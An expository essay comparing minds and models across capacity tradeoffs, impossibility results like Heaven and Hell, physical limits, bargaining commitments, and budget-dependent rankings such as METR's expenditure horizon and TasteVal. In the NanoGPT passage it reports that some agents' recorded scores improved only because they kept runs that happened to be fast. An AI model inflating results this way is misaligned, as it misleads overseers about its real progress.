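The theorem shows that a good arrangement exists, but training may not produce it. It also counts only dimensions, not the parameters a model needs to turn text into points, and it assumes that all languages express the same concepts. When Bafna and colleagues trained small networks on up to 100 languages, representations got worse on every measure in four of eight set-ups. In the other four, the languages under test generally kept plenty of training text. This suggests that training conditions cause much of the curse in representations, which is compatible with the tradeoffs in *ATLAS* because that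 paper describes models as people currently train them.

### The competition barrier between speech and text

Different kinds of data also compete for capacity. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023) converted text, speech, images, code and descriptions of molecules into tokens and trained models on one kind or on two together. Two kinds of data are in *competition* if one model trained on both does worse than two separate models trained on the same amounts of each. They are in *synergy* if the joint model does better, and the *competition barrier* is the boundary between the two cases.

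The formula for the loss of the joint model is

joint loss = average of the two separate losses − *C* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the total number of tokens and the constants are specific to the pair. *C* is the most the two kinds of data can gain from what they have in common. The last two terms are the cost of learning both with limited parameters and data. As the model and its data grow, these costs shrink while *C* stays the same, so any pair with a positive *C* eventually crosses the barrier.

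For speech and text, the formula predicted that crossing the barrier with the least compute would take 28.35 billion parameters and 45.12 billion tokens. Aghajanyan and colleagues tested this by training models with 350 million, 2.7 billion and 30 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens. The 30-billion-parameter model crossed the barrier, as predicted. This is good evidence for the formula, although they tested only one pair of modalities at that size.

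Crossing the barrier doesn't establish dominance, since a joint model could lower the average while being slightly worse at text than the text specialist.

### Interference between text, images and sound

Later work separates the effects that this average combines. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, ran 268 experiments on text, images and audio, with models of up to 8.3 billion parameters that activate only some of their parts for each token. They estimate how many parameters are effectively available to each kind of data as

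effective parameters = *N* × exp(*c*(1 − *h*)),

where *h* is that kind's share of the training mixture and *c* measures how sensitive it is to sharing. When a kind of data makes up a tenth of the mixture, text has the effective use of about 66% of the parameters, images 47% and audio only 19%. To give audio as much effective capacity as it would have alone, the model would have to be about 5.4 times as large, against 1.5 times for text.

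These fractions stay the same as a model grows, but the loss from having too few parameters shrinks, so the penalty for sharing shrinks too. Adding parameters does less to reduce interference in the data. For example, images make audio data considerably less useful, while audio has no reliable effect on text or images. In the formula, only more data reduces that part of the loss. Khandelwal and colleagues checked their predictions on three new runs, including one with a larger model, and eight of nine predicted losses were within 2.6% of the measured ones.

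Grouping tasks can also hide a benefit here. Khandelwal and colleagues fitted image understanding and image generation separately, and found that text helped models with understanding but hurt them at generation. When the two are grouped, text appears to interfere with learning about images.

As models grow, one side of a tradeoff may also shrink while the other does not. In *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026) trained models of 189 million to 3.5 billion parameters on mixtures of text and captioned images. A larger share of captioned images made models better at predicting captions and worse at predicting text. The difference in caption loss between mixtures shrank with the square root of model size, so it would be about four times smaller in the largest model than in the smallest. The difference in text loss did not shrink. In the paper's formula, a larger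 model still has a lower loss on both captions and text than a smaller one trained on the same mixture.

Some joint abilities also need the right data before added capacity can help. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, criticise earlier formulas, including the competition barrier, for ignoring how much of the data comes in matched pairs. In one of their tasks, a model sees one digit, hears another and has to give the last digit of their sum, so neither input is useful alone. Only paired examples helped, and only after the model had seen about 2,900 different pairs, or about 40,000 counting repeats. Unpaired examples helped only with what a single input could reveal. The pattern was similar at other model sizes on two of their three tasks, so a larger model does not seem to make up for missing pairs.

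Aghajanyan and colleagues took their speech and text from separate collections. Ma and Narayanan's account therefore implies that the gain at 30 billion parameters must have come from information that either speech or text can carry alone. The gain is weak evidence about tasks that require both at once.

### Fitting data smoothly

These formulas are fitted to experiments, but a theorem also describes what a small model must give up. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider a model that learns from *n* noisy examples, each described by *d* numbers. About *n* parameters are generally enough to fit the examples, but fitting them smoothly, so that a small change in the input can't cause a large change in the output, takes about *nd*.

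The measure of smoothness is the *Lipschitz constant*, the largest ratio between a change in a model's output and the change in input that caused it. By the theorem, a model with *p* parameters that fits *n* examples in *d* dimensions more closely than the noise level has a Lipschitz constant at least of order √(*nd*/*p*). If we ignore constants and logarithmic factors, a model with 60,000 parameters that fits 60,000 examples in 100 dimensions this closely has a Lipschitz constant of at least 10. That minimum falls to 5 with 240,000 parameters and to 1 with 6 million.

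The proof uses *isoperimetry*, a property of many high-dimensional distributions that makes a smooth function take nearly the same value almost everywhere. Suppose each label is randomly +1 or −1. A function with Lipschitz constant *L* then matches all *n* labels with probability at most about exp(−*nd*/*L*²). A model with *p* parameters can produce roughly exp(*p*) meaningfully different functions. One of them has a reasonable chance of fitting all the labels only if *p* is at least about *nd*/*L*², which rearranges to the bound in the theorem.

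At a fixed size, a model has to trade closeness of fit against smoothness, but with enough parameters it can fit the data both closely and smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke describe a function that does this with *n*(*d* + 1) parameters, so their bound is nearly the best possible. Training a large network and then compressing it into a small one doesn't avoid the tradeoff, because the small network is subject to almost the same bound. Stopping training before the model fits the noise can avoid it, because the theorem applies only to models that fit some of the noise.

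Bubeck and Sellke compared the theorem with earlier experiments on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Networks in those experiments began to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to the images at about 200,000 parameters and kept improving up to about 3 million. The theorem suggests 1 to 10 million parameters for MNIST and 10 to 100 billion for ImageNet, a larger image collection. At the time, networks trained for robustness had at most about a billion. Bubeck and Sellke call these comparisons highly speculative because they depend on guesses about the noise and the images' true number of dimensions.

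The factor of *d* also depends on isoperimetry. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) proved a bound for arbitrary data within a limited region, but it is only of order √(*n*/*p*), so it no longer requires *d* times as many parameters. In *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, Peter (2026) keeps the original rate for several wider classes of data, including examples that depend on the ones before them. Peter also cites a type of model that stays fragile however many parameters it has, so size may be necessary for smoothness but not sufficient.

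### Small specialists against large general models

Added capacity relieves many of these tradeoffs, but small specialised models beat much larger general ones on some tasks. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) compared the two at identifying relations between things mentioned in a text, such as cause and effect. Models with fewer than a billion parameters scored 0.88 on one standard test after training for the task, while leading general models scored 0.70. The general models got no training examples, so the specialists had a larger budget of relevant data. The result shows that size alone does not guarantee dominance, but it does not show how the general models would do with the same training.

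The same study also measured the tradeoff between small models. One trained on both general and literary texts scored about two points lower in each domain than the specialist for that domain, which is a small loss for covering both.

The evidence from medicine is mixed. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) found that medical training made a 7-billion-parameter model win about 3.5 times as often against a 24-billion-parameter general model. This narrowed the gap, but the smaller model also became wordier and sometimes mixed languages. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a medically trained version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 did worse than the general version on two tests of medical jargon. Specialized training can therefore make a model less general without improving it in its own field.

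Specialist models can also do badly outside their own task. *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026) trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter model for different customer-support tasks. The version trained for chatbot replies scored 18.1 at answering questions, while the versions trained for that task scored 39.6 or 45.8, depending on the training method. At summarising conversations it scored 14.4, compared with about 53 for the versions trained to summarise. A company that uses such models needs a reliable way to send each request to the right one.

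Training one model on the four tasks in turn was a poor substitute. When each round could change all the parameters, the score on the first task fell from 99.5 to 25.9 by the end. With a method that trains only a small set of added parameters, it fell from 97.8 to 78.6. The underlying model was the same size in both cases, so much of the larger drop came from the training method rather than a limit on what a model that size can do.

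## Tradeoffs that no budget removes

Adding capacity weakens many tradeoffs in trained models, but some tradeoffs would remain even for a mind with unlimited computation. These arise when one choice has to serve two tasks and the best choice for one is bad for the other.

### Heaven and Hell

Hutter gives a minimal example in the 2003 paper on AIXItl. An agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and only its first action matters. In one environment, starting with 0 brings a reward of 1 in every cycle, and starting with 1 brings no reward. The other environment reverses these rewards.

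Over 100 cycles, an agent whose first action is 0 collects a reward of 100 in one environment and nothing in the other. An agent whose first action is 1 gets the reverse, and an agent that chooses by coin flip has an expected reward of 50 in each. Any agent's expected rewards in the two environments add up to 100, so no agent can reach the ideal point of 100 in both.

More computation can't help, because nothing that happens before the first action indicates which environment the agent is in. One bit of advance information would be enough, so a larger data budget could resolve this case. But we can then describe two other environments in which the agent receives the same data and the outcomes are again opposite.

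The loss is so large because the agent can't correct its mistake. Guessing the first digit of a hidden sequence of 0s and 1s involves the same conflict, since any guess is wrong for half of the possible sequences, but a wrong guess is only one error. In another of Hutter's examples, which lies between these two, one action out of many is correct, and the agent can keep trying until it finds it. With 1,000 actions, an unlucky agent makes 999 errors, whatever order it tries them in. Over a million cycles, those errors lose it about 0.1% of the possible reward. But if the correct action is a password of 100 random bits, there are about 10³⁰ possibilities, and the search would outlast any real agent.

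Hutter thought it unfair to blame an agent heavily for one wrong decision it made without enough information. He proposed counting wrong decisions instead of lost rewards, and calling an agent asymptotically optimal if the fraction of its decisions that are wrong shrinks to zero. By that standard, the wrong choice in Heaven and Hell is a single error, however much reward it loses. The drawback, according to *AIXIjs* (2017), is that once an agent falls into a trap it can't leave, no other policy would do better from there, so everything it does counts as optimal. In uncertain environments with traps, an agent can meet the standard only if it explores so boldly that it eventually falls into one.

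### Every policy is Pareto optimal

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) extended the conflict to all agents. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. If we treat each environment as a task and expected reward as the score, a policy is Pareto optimal when no other policy dominates it. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal if the task set includes all computable environments.

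To see why, suppose someone claims that a brilliant policy dominates a dull one that always presses the left of two buttons. We can refute the claim as follows:

1. Find the shortest history that both policies could produce and after which they act differently in a way that affects their rewards. There must be one, or they would always score the same.
2. Build an environment that gives every agent the observations and rewards in that history, whatever the agent does.
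3. At the point where the policies differ, have the environment give a reward of 1 forever to an agent that presses left and 0 forever to an agent that presses right.
4. The dull policy now scores higher than the brilliant one in this environment, so the brilliant policy doesn't dominate it.

Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments", because they reward one policy and punish its rivals. A buddy environment is computable even if the policy it rewards is not, since its program only needs to store one finite history and one action. It also needs only finitely many internal states, so the theorem holds for task sets much smaller than the set of all computable environments.

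Since no policy is dominated, any two policies either tie in every environment or are incomparable. Hutter had earlier proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal and described this as a necessary condition for an optimal agent. The new theorem shows that every policy meets this condition, even one that always takes the same action.

Under the No Free Lunch theorem, a searcher with more lookups can dominate one with fewer. This result is stronger in one way, because extra resources don't help a mind dominate the dull policy. To do better than that policy in even one environment, a mind must at some point act differently from it, and in some other environment it will do worse because of that difference.

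### Which environments should count

Dominance is therefore informative only over a restricted set of tasks. One reason to exclude buddy environments is that every policy has its own, so including them all doesn't help us identify which policies are more capable.

But we can't exclude these environments just because they are strange. Heaven and Hell is about as simple as an environment can be, and ordinary life has similar cases. A manager may promote only people who share the manager's habits. A computer account opens only for someone with the password, so its owner beats every other mind at logging in. Most people would attribute the owner's success to information, not intelligence, and leave the task out of a comparison of minds.

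Hutter discussed several restrictions, including one to *passive* environments, where the agent's actions don't affect what happens next, as in weather forecasting. A wrong guess then does no lasting harm, and Hutter expected one universal agent to do nearly as well as possible in all such environments. He also claimed that AIXI can asymptotically learn every "relevant" problem. He conceded that strange environments might be exceptions but expected them to be irrelevant to AI. Without an independent definition of relevance, it is hard to see what would count against this claim.

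We could instead keep all the environments and give the simpler ones more weight. Leike and Hutter show that the result then depends on the programming language we use to measure simplicity. They construct languages in which very short programs describe environments that punish any departure from a chosen policy. With a suitable language, an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent can. If we require that the language be easy to translate into a standard one, we still have to choose the standard.

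A more practical solution is to define tasks broadly. Suppose a signpost stands before the choice in Heaven and Hell and is right nine times out of ten. An agent that follows it reaches heaven 90% of the time, compared with 50% for an agent that flips a coin. If we treat each combination of environment and signpost as a separate task, the two agents are incomparable, because the coin-flipper does better whenever the signpost is wrong. But the agent that follows the signpost is better if the task is to choose well at signposted forks in general.

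Most tasks that interest people are broad in this way. A medical exam tests diagnosis over many patients, including a few whose symptoms mislead every good doctor. Anyone making a dominance claim has to decide how broad the tasks are, and others can judge that choice by the purpose of the comparison. A hospital choosing a diagnostic system cares about all its patients, while a patient with misleading symptoms has reason to care about the exceptions.

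### Size and the speed of light

A mind with more hardware usually takes up more space, and because no signal travels faster than light, the minimum delay between its farthest parts grows. Light takes about 43 milliseconds to cross a mind the size of the Earth and almost half a second to cross one the size of Jupiter.

The faster a computer runs, the smaller it must be for all its parts to work in step. Centauri Dreams' *Computation Between the Stars* (2018) notes that light travels just over an inch in one cycle of a 10-gigahertz computer. In *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, the researcher Anders Sandberg estimates that the radius must be less than half the distance light travels in one cycle, which is 15 centimetres for a one-nanosecond cycle. A planet-sized mind whose parts all stayed in step could run at only about 25 cycles per second.

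Light takes less than 50 milliseconds to cross the Earth, which is a long delay for a computer but not for a person. Sandberg puts signal delays in the human brain at anywhere from a few milliseconds to 100. As a mind grows larger, the speed of light therefore puts it at a disadvantage against small machines well before it does so against people.

Heat makes the conflict worse. Sandberg calculates that a ball of one type of circuit, cooled only by radiation from its surface, could have a radius of at most 470 metres at full speed. Running the circuits at 3% of that speed cuts their heat a thousandfold and allows a radius of 470 kilometres. The larger machine does about 30 million times as much computation in total, but each step takes about 30 times as long. People face a mild version of this choice when they trade accuracy for speed in a decision.

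One objection is that a large mind can contain a small, fast part. The 470-kilometre machine could include a copy of the 470-metre one and give it all the urgent tasks. The larger machine would then match the smaller one on those tasks and beat it on tasks that need more computation, so it would dominate. Sandberg describes a similar design, in which a large system consists of smaller ones that are each synchronised internally and communicate with each other more slowly.

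However, the fast part of a mind can't make full use of the rest. If an answer is due in one millisecond, a signal can reach at most 150 kilometres away and return in time. This limits every mind equally, so it gives a smaller mind no advantage.

A mind that must act in distant places at once faces a forced choice. Suppose sensors on opposite sides of an Earth-sized mind each detect something new, and both sides must respond within 10 milliseconds. If each side acts on what it has just detected, their actions may conflict. If both follow a plan made in advance, their actions agree but don't take the new information into account. If they communicate before acting, they respond too late.

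A mind that knows whether agreement or fresh information matters more can choose the best arrangement for either situation. The conflict is unavoidable only if the mind must settle on one arrangement before it learns which matters more, as in the Heaven and Hell example.

### Whether a bundle of parts is one mind

If a large mind is a collection of parts that rarely communicate, we might doubt that it is one mind. *Possible Psychology of a Matrioshka Brain* (Schwitzgebel, 2014) is about nested shells of computers around a star. Their designers must choose between a very slow unified system and fast parts that share their results after a delay. Schwitzgebel sees no compelling reason for such a system to be as unified as a person, but suggests that it might not count as a single brain if it spent too many resources fighting itself.

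The lecture notes *Matrioshka Brains*, which draw on a 1999 paper by Sandberg, measure coherence with the ratio

*S* = size / (time per step × signal speed).

A human brain is about 10 centimetres across and its signals travel at 100 metres per second, so a signal takes about a millisecond to cross it. Each step also takes about a millisecond, so the ratio of crossing time to step time is about 1. For an Earth-sized computer with nanosecond steps and signals at the speed of light, the ratio would be about 42 million. Each part would take millions of steps before a signal from a distant part could reach it.

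A reader of Schwitzgebel's post proposed a different test, in which the parts form one mind if the whole can renew their instructions before they start pursuing their own projects. By that test, parts that compute very quickly but rarely change their goals could still belong to one slow mind, even if the ratio is high.

To compare minds, we only need a consistent rule for what counts as one mind. If loosely connected parts count as one mind, then a company or a research community should too, and we have to compare the large machine with those as well as with individual people. If they don't, we have to compare the machine's fast and slow parts separately. A medium-sized rival might then be incomparable with both, because it is slower than the fast part but has more computation, and faster than the slow part but has less.

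### When weakness is an advantage

Conflicts can also come from how other minds respond. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost them over $21,000, more than the house is worth to them. A seller who knows this, and who would rather sell for $16,000 than not at all, has to accept that price, so the buyer gains by giving up options.

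Schelling (1980) gives further examples in *The Strategy of Conflict*. A secret ballot protects voters from threats because they can't prove how they voted. An army may burn the bridges behind it to convince the enemy that it won't retreat. Schelling adds that someone facing extortion may rationally wish to be less rational. He describes rationality as "a collection of attributes" rather than a one-dimensional scale, since people can depart from it in many directions.

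These examples seem to show that a more capable mind can do worse because it is more capable. To test this, we can separate what the buyer can do from what the seller believes. Suppose the two would settle on $18,000 if the seller knew the buyer was free to pay more than $16,000. The table shows the buyer's gain.

| | Seller believes the buyer is bound | Seller believes the buyer is free |
|---|---|---|
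| Buyer is bound | $4,000 | $0 (no sale) |
| Buyer is free | $4,000 | $2,000 |

Whatever the seller believes, a buyer who is free to pay more does at least as well as one who is bound not to. The ability to pay more hurts the buyer only when the seller knows about it. Schelling likewise calls a commitment "a needless surrender of flexibility" unless the other side can see and understand it, so his examples are mainly about reputation rather than ability.

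A mind's abilities and its reputation for them can be hard to separate in practice. Schelling observes that it is easier to prove a true claim than a false one, and that a sophisticated negotiator may struggle to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate one. If others can inspect a mind closely, its reputation will tend to match its abilities. But a capable mind can often gain the advantage of weakness by binding itself, as the buyer does with the bet. A weaker mind may lack the ability to make commitments that others can see and trust.

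A tradeoff remains when a mind has to commit without knowing what the other side has done. Schelling describes people bargaining by letter, where an offer becomes binding when one person signs it, but the other learns of it only when it arrives. Suppose the seller may already have signed a letter refusing anything below $19,000. A buyer who signs a commitment to pay no more than $16,000 gains $4,000 if the seller hasn't signed and nothing if the seller has. A buyer who doesn't sign gains $2,000 if the seller hasn't signed and $1,000 if the seller has, so neither policy dominates. More computation may help the buyer predict what the seller has done, but it can't make either policy the best choice in both cases.

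### How ceilings differ from tradeoffs

A *ceiling* is a limit on how well any mind can do at a task. To tell ceilings from tradeoffs, we can find the best score any mind could achieve on each task separately, whatever its budget. If one mind could achieve all of those scores, there may be ceilings but there is no lasting tradeoff. In Heaven and Hell, the best score on each task is 100, but no mind that has to act without information can expect 100 on both.

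Some limits on prediction remain however much time and memory a program has. Suppose a program predicts each digit of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s from the digits before it, and say that it learns the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Every such program fails to learn the computable sequence in which each digit is the opposite of its prediction. *Algorithmic identification of probabilities is hard* (2014) describes a similar limit for programs that must find a rule generating the sequence.

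Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, shows that this kind of failure is extremely common. Any predictor, computable or not, learns only countably many of the uncountably many sequences, because there are only countably many finite openings, and after each one only one continuation makes all of the predictor's later guesses correct.

Belot also quotes the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who pointed out that for any predicting machine, we can build another that learns everything the first one does and also the sequence that defeated it. So there is no best predicting machine, but this isn't a tradeoff, because we can improve any machine without giving anything up.

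In other results that Belot describes, each method has an "evil twin" that succeeds in an entirely different set of situations. A third method can sometimes dominate both, which removes the tradeoff. Suppose a predictor's twin always guesses the opposite digit, so that no sequence can be learned by both. A third predictor can run both and copy whichever has made fewer mistakes so far. If one of them eventually stops making mistakes, the other keeps making them, so the third predictor ends up copying the right one permanently. It therefore learns every sequence that either twin learns. This works because early mistakes don't count against a predictor by this standard. The same method fails in Heaven and Hell, where the first mistake is decisive.

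A ceiling can still affect how minds compare, because minds that reach it are tied. No machine can beat a person who plays tic-tac-toe perfectly, so no machine is better than that person at every task. But even if Kelly were right that people may already have reached the limit on some dimensions of intelligence, a machine could match them there and still dominate them by being better at something else.

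## Rankings that reverse when the budget changes

Two minds with the same budget can swap ranks when that budget grows. One may be ahead after an hour's work and behind after a week's. "The same budget" is also ambiguous, because minds use several resources at once, and giving two minds equal amounts of one often gives them unequal amounts of another.

### Budgets are only partially ordered

One budget is larger than another if it has at least as much of every resource and more of at least one. This is dominance applied to budgets, and it leaves some pairs unranked. One processor for 100 hours and 100 processors for one hour both provide 100 processor-hours, but neither budget is larger, because the first has more time and the second has more processors.

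*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well people and AI models plan experiments in AI research. Jaffe and Sherburn explain that time and processors aren't interchangeable, because a long run lets a researcher learn from each result before designing the next experiment, while a bigger cluster of processors only allows more experiments per round.

TasteVal shows that budgets equal in processor time can be unequal in money. Each person or model got 40 hours on one H100, a processor widely used for AI, and up to 120 hours of elapsed time. A run planned by a human expert cost $9,123 on average, including salary, about 32 times the $282 average for a run planned by the best model.

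Prices let us convert every resource into money, which puts all budgets in a single order, but that order can change when prices do. At TasteVal's rates of $119 for an hour of an expert's time and $2.50 for an hour of a processor's, ten expert-hours with 100 processor-hours cost $1,440, and five expert-hours with 400 processor-hours cost $1,595. If the price of processors halved, the budget with more expert time would cost more, at $1,315 against $1,095. In *Expenditure Horizon*, the AI evaluation nonprofit METR (2026) still prefers to compare people and AI by money, because a laboratory deciding which to pay for has to compare their costs.

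### Performance curves that cross

A *performance curve* gives a mind's performance on a task as a function of its budget. The table shows two invented minds working on one task. Hazel starts with a higher score than Juniper but gains only 4 points each time its hours double, while Juniper gains 12.

| Hours | Hazel | Juniper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 16 |
| 2 | 44 | 28 |
| 4 | 48 | 40 |
| 8 | 52 | 52 |
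| 16 | 56 | 64 |
| 32 | 60 | 76 |

Hazel is ahead until the eighth hour and Juniper is ahead afterwards. In a July note on ways to measure AI ability, METR (2026) defines one curve as dominating another if it is at least as high at every budget and higher at some, which is much like our definition for profiles. By that definition, neither Hazel nor Juniper dominates. If we count the same job with two hours and with 16 hours as separate tasks, Hazel and Juniper are incomparable in the ordinary sense.

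The crossing point depends on which resource we hold equal. Suppose Hazel costs $10 an hour and Juniper costs $100. With ten hours each, Juniper leads 55.9 to 53.3. With $1,000 each, Juniper still gets ten hours but Hazel gets 100, and Hazel leads 66.6 to 55.9. Juniper doesn't catch up until each has spent about $2,500.

We could measure a mind's curve by recording its score at intervals during one long run, or by giving it a separate run at each budget. METR points out that the two methods may give different results, because someone who expects to work for a week will plan differently from someone who expects to work for a day. A person halfway through a week-long plan may have produced little so far.

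### Research engineering and the low-hanging fruit

The best-known real reversal comes from RE-Bench, a test of seven difficult machine-learning engineering problems that Wijk, Lin and colleagues published in November 2024. Each problem is meant to take a person eight hours. Scores are continuous, so attempts can be compared at any point. According to METR, AI agents did better than human experts on small budgets and worse on large ones, and the same pattern appeared in PaperBench, a 2025 test in which agents try to reproduce published AI research.

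METR explains the pattern with a model of apple-picking. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks those apples quickly, but running it again adds little because the apples within its reach are gone. People pick more slowly but can reach higher. The model predicts that an agent will look worse relative to people if other agents have already worked on the problem, but that earlier work by people won't affect the comparison.

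An agent's *expenditure horizon* is METR's term for the budget at which the two curves cross. METR estimated it for six AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100s. Contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes in April 2026. Two of the most prolific contestants told METR that six of their improvements, worth 9.8% in total, took about 142 hours. METR used this and an AI model's estimates for other entries to put the human cost of a further 1% improvement at roughly $2,500.

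METR then gave each AI model up to $10,000 and five days to improve a record from March 2026. Two of the older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made no real progress. Their recorded scores improved only because training times vary from run to run and the agents kept the runs that happened to be fast. Opus 4.8 sped up training by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%. The contest's maintainer judged that around 70% of these two models' ideas were good enough to adopt, but said they mostly adjusted settings.

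The estimated horizons depend heavily on how fast we think people would have made the same progress.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

In the top row, GPT-5.5 had the larger speedup with a budget of $160 and Opus 4.8 had the larger one with $3,300, which implies that their curves cross. GPT-5.5's lead at $160 may be noise, since the speedup was about 0.16%.

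METR also calculated the budgets in this comparison somewhat differently for agents and people. It counted the cost of the agents' experiments, which made up 70 to 90% of spending in most runs, but only working time for people. The two contestants had each spent about $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records, so including it would raise the human cost only slightly. The agents' figure is more questionable, because METR's set-up gave them 32 processors continuously and probably encouraged wasteful experiments. METR doubts that a cheaper set-up would move the horizons much, since the agents' curves had nearly levelled off by then.

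### Where people and models stand with 40 hours of computing

An agent that stays ahead of people at every budget has no expenditure horizon, because the curves never cross. TasteVal, published in October 2026, suggests that on some research tasks the best models are now ahead at budgets that would have favoured people two years ago.

The goal in each of its eight tasks, such as choosing training data or adapting a trained model, is to get the best result possible in 40 processor-hours. The person or model being tested only plans experiments and interprets the results. A separate AI model, the same one in every run, writes and runs the code. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and had at least two attempt each task. They compared the models with the best human attempt at each task, so the human baseline is a small version of the human envelope.

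A *compute multiplier* measures a model's efficiency relative to an expert's. If an expert needs 40 processor-hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This average doesn't establish dominance, because multipliers often differed by orders of magnitude between tasks, and the expert may have been ahead on some of them.

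We can compare two performance curves horizontally, by the budget each mind needs for a given score, or vertically, by the scores they reach on a given budget. The two comparisons can give very different impressions. A mind that always scores 4 points more than Hazel is only about 8% better after eight hours, but it reaches each of Hazel's scores in half the time. In TasteVal, the best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, measured as a share of the expert's improvement over a weak starting solution, doubled only every 14.6 months. The multiplier would matter more to someone short of processors than the final score would, and the reverse is true for someone with plenty.

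Newer models also keep improving for longer. Only 21% of GPT-5's runs made any progress after the first 30 processor-hours, compared with 43% for Claude Fable 5.1. On the apple-picking account, newer models can reach higher branches, which would move any crossing point to a larger budget. But Jaffe and Sherburn found no idea new to the literature in the experiments they examined, so the highest branches may still be out of reach. The experts' solutions contained no new ideas either.

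TasteVal does not account for the computation a model spends on thinking. Making Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments raised its total cost by 53% and its efficiency by an estimated 38%, although the efficiency gain was within the margin of error. The model's results also depended on the information it was given. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts it was compared with had seen the rule, so nobody knows whether hiding it would have lowered people's performance as much.

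Most researchers who use AI work with it rather than working alone or leaving everything to an agent. METR expects a person who uses AI sensibly to do better at every budget than either the person or the AI would alone, though it acknowledges evidence that AI help sometimes makes people less productive. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compared people using Claude Fable 5 with people using the older Opus 4.6 to speed up a training program. The Fable 5 users needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight. Everyone had the same human budget, and the model determined how the teams ranked.

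### General intelligence indexed by human time

If rankings depend on budgets, a definition of general intelligence could specify a budget. Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, calls a system a *t-AGI* if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. A one-second AGI would recognise objects in pictures and tell whether sentences are grammatical. A one-hour AGI would pass exams and diagnose patients, and a one-month AGI would write large pieces of software or found a company. Ngo thought a one-year AGI would beat people at basically everything, because longer projects can nearly always be split into shorter ones.

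This definition sets a budget only for the humans. Ngo left out the system's computation, expecting that a system able to do a task could almost always do it with a negligible share of the world's computers. On a fixed list of tasks, more time can only make people harder to beat, so a system that beats experts who have an hour also beats experts who have a minute. The definition is weaker than dominance because it requires the system to beat most experts on most tasks, not all experts on all tasks.

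One reader objected that the physicist Ed Witten could answer many questions about string theory in a second, using intuitions built up over years. If we count only that second, no AI of the time was a one-second AGI on those questions. Ngo replied that the questions were cherry-picked, and that an AI could also pose questions no person could answer in a second. Their disagreement depends on whether the budget includes learning, since Witten's answers would rely on his career much as a model's rely on its training run. A patient who needs a diagnosis now has no reason to count the doctor's years at medical school, but someone deciding whether to train a doctor or a model has reason to count the training.

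Ngo also extended the definition to groups. A *(t, n)-AGI* beats any group of *n* people working together for time *t*. When thinking about superintelligence, Ngo usually had in mind one year and eight billion people.

### What time horizons keep and drop

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, turned the idea into a measurement and credited Ngo with proposing it. They estimated how long skilled people take over 170 tasks, from choosing the right file in a few seconds to projects of up to 30 hours, mostly by timing them. They then had AI models attempt the same tasks and fitted the formula

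*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)),

where *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time people take, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. The constant *h* is the model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time. For OpenAI's o3 it was about 110 minutes. Horizons for 80% success were roughly a fifth as long, so a model with a two-hour horizon would succeed four times in five at tasks of about 24 minutes and, by the symmetry of the curve, once in five at tasks of ten hours.

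Like t-AGI, the time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people and allows the AI as much computation as it can benefit from. It does not measure how long the AI works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The time horizon drops Ngo's requirement of beating most experts at most cognitive tasks. A model only has to pass the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A model's results can be very uneven even on tasks near its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

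A pass mark also hides crossings. On RE-Bench problems, Kwa and colleagues counted an agent as successful if it matched the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. An agent that led people for the first two hours and then stalled below that score would get the same fail as an agent that made no progress.

A model's time horizon depends on which people are timed. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to fix problems in METR's software, because the maintainers already knew the code. The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times. A model that can do a contractor's five-hour task may therefore be doing what a maintainer does in an hour or less, and its horizon would be shorter if it were based on maintainers' times.

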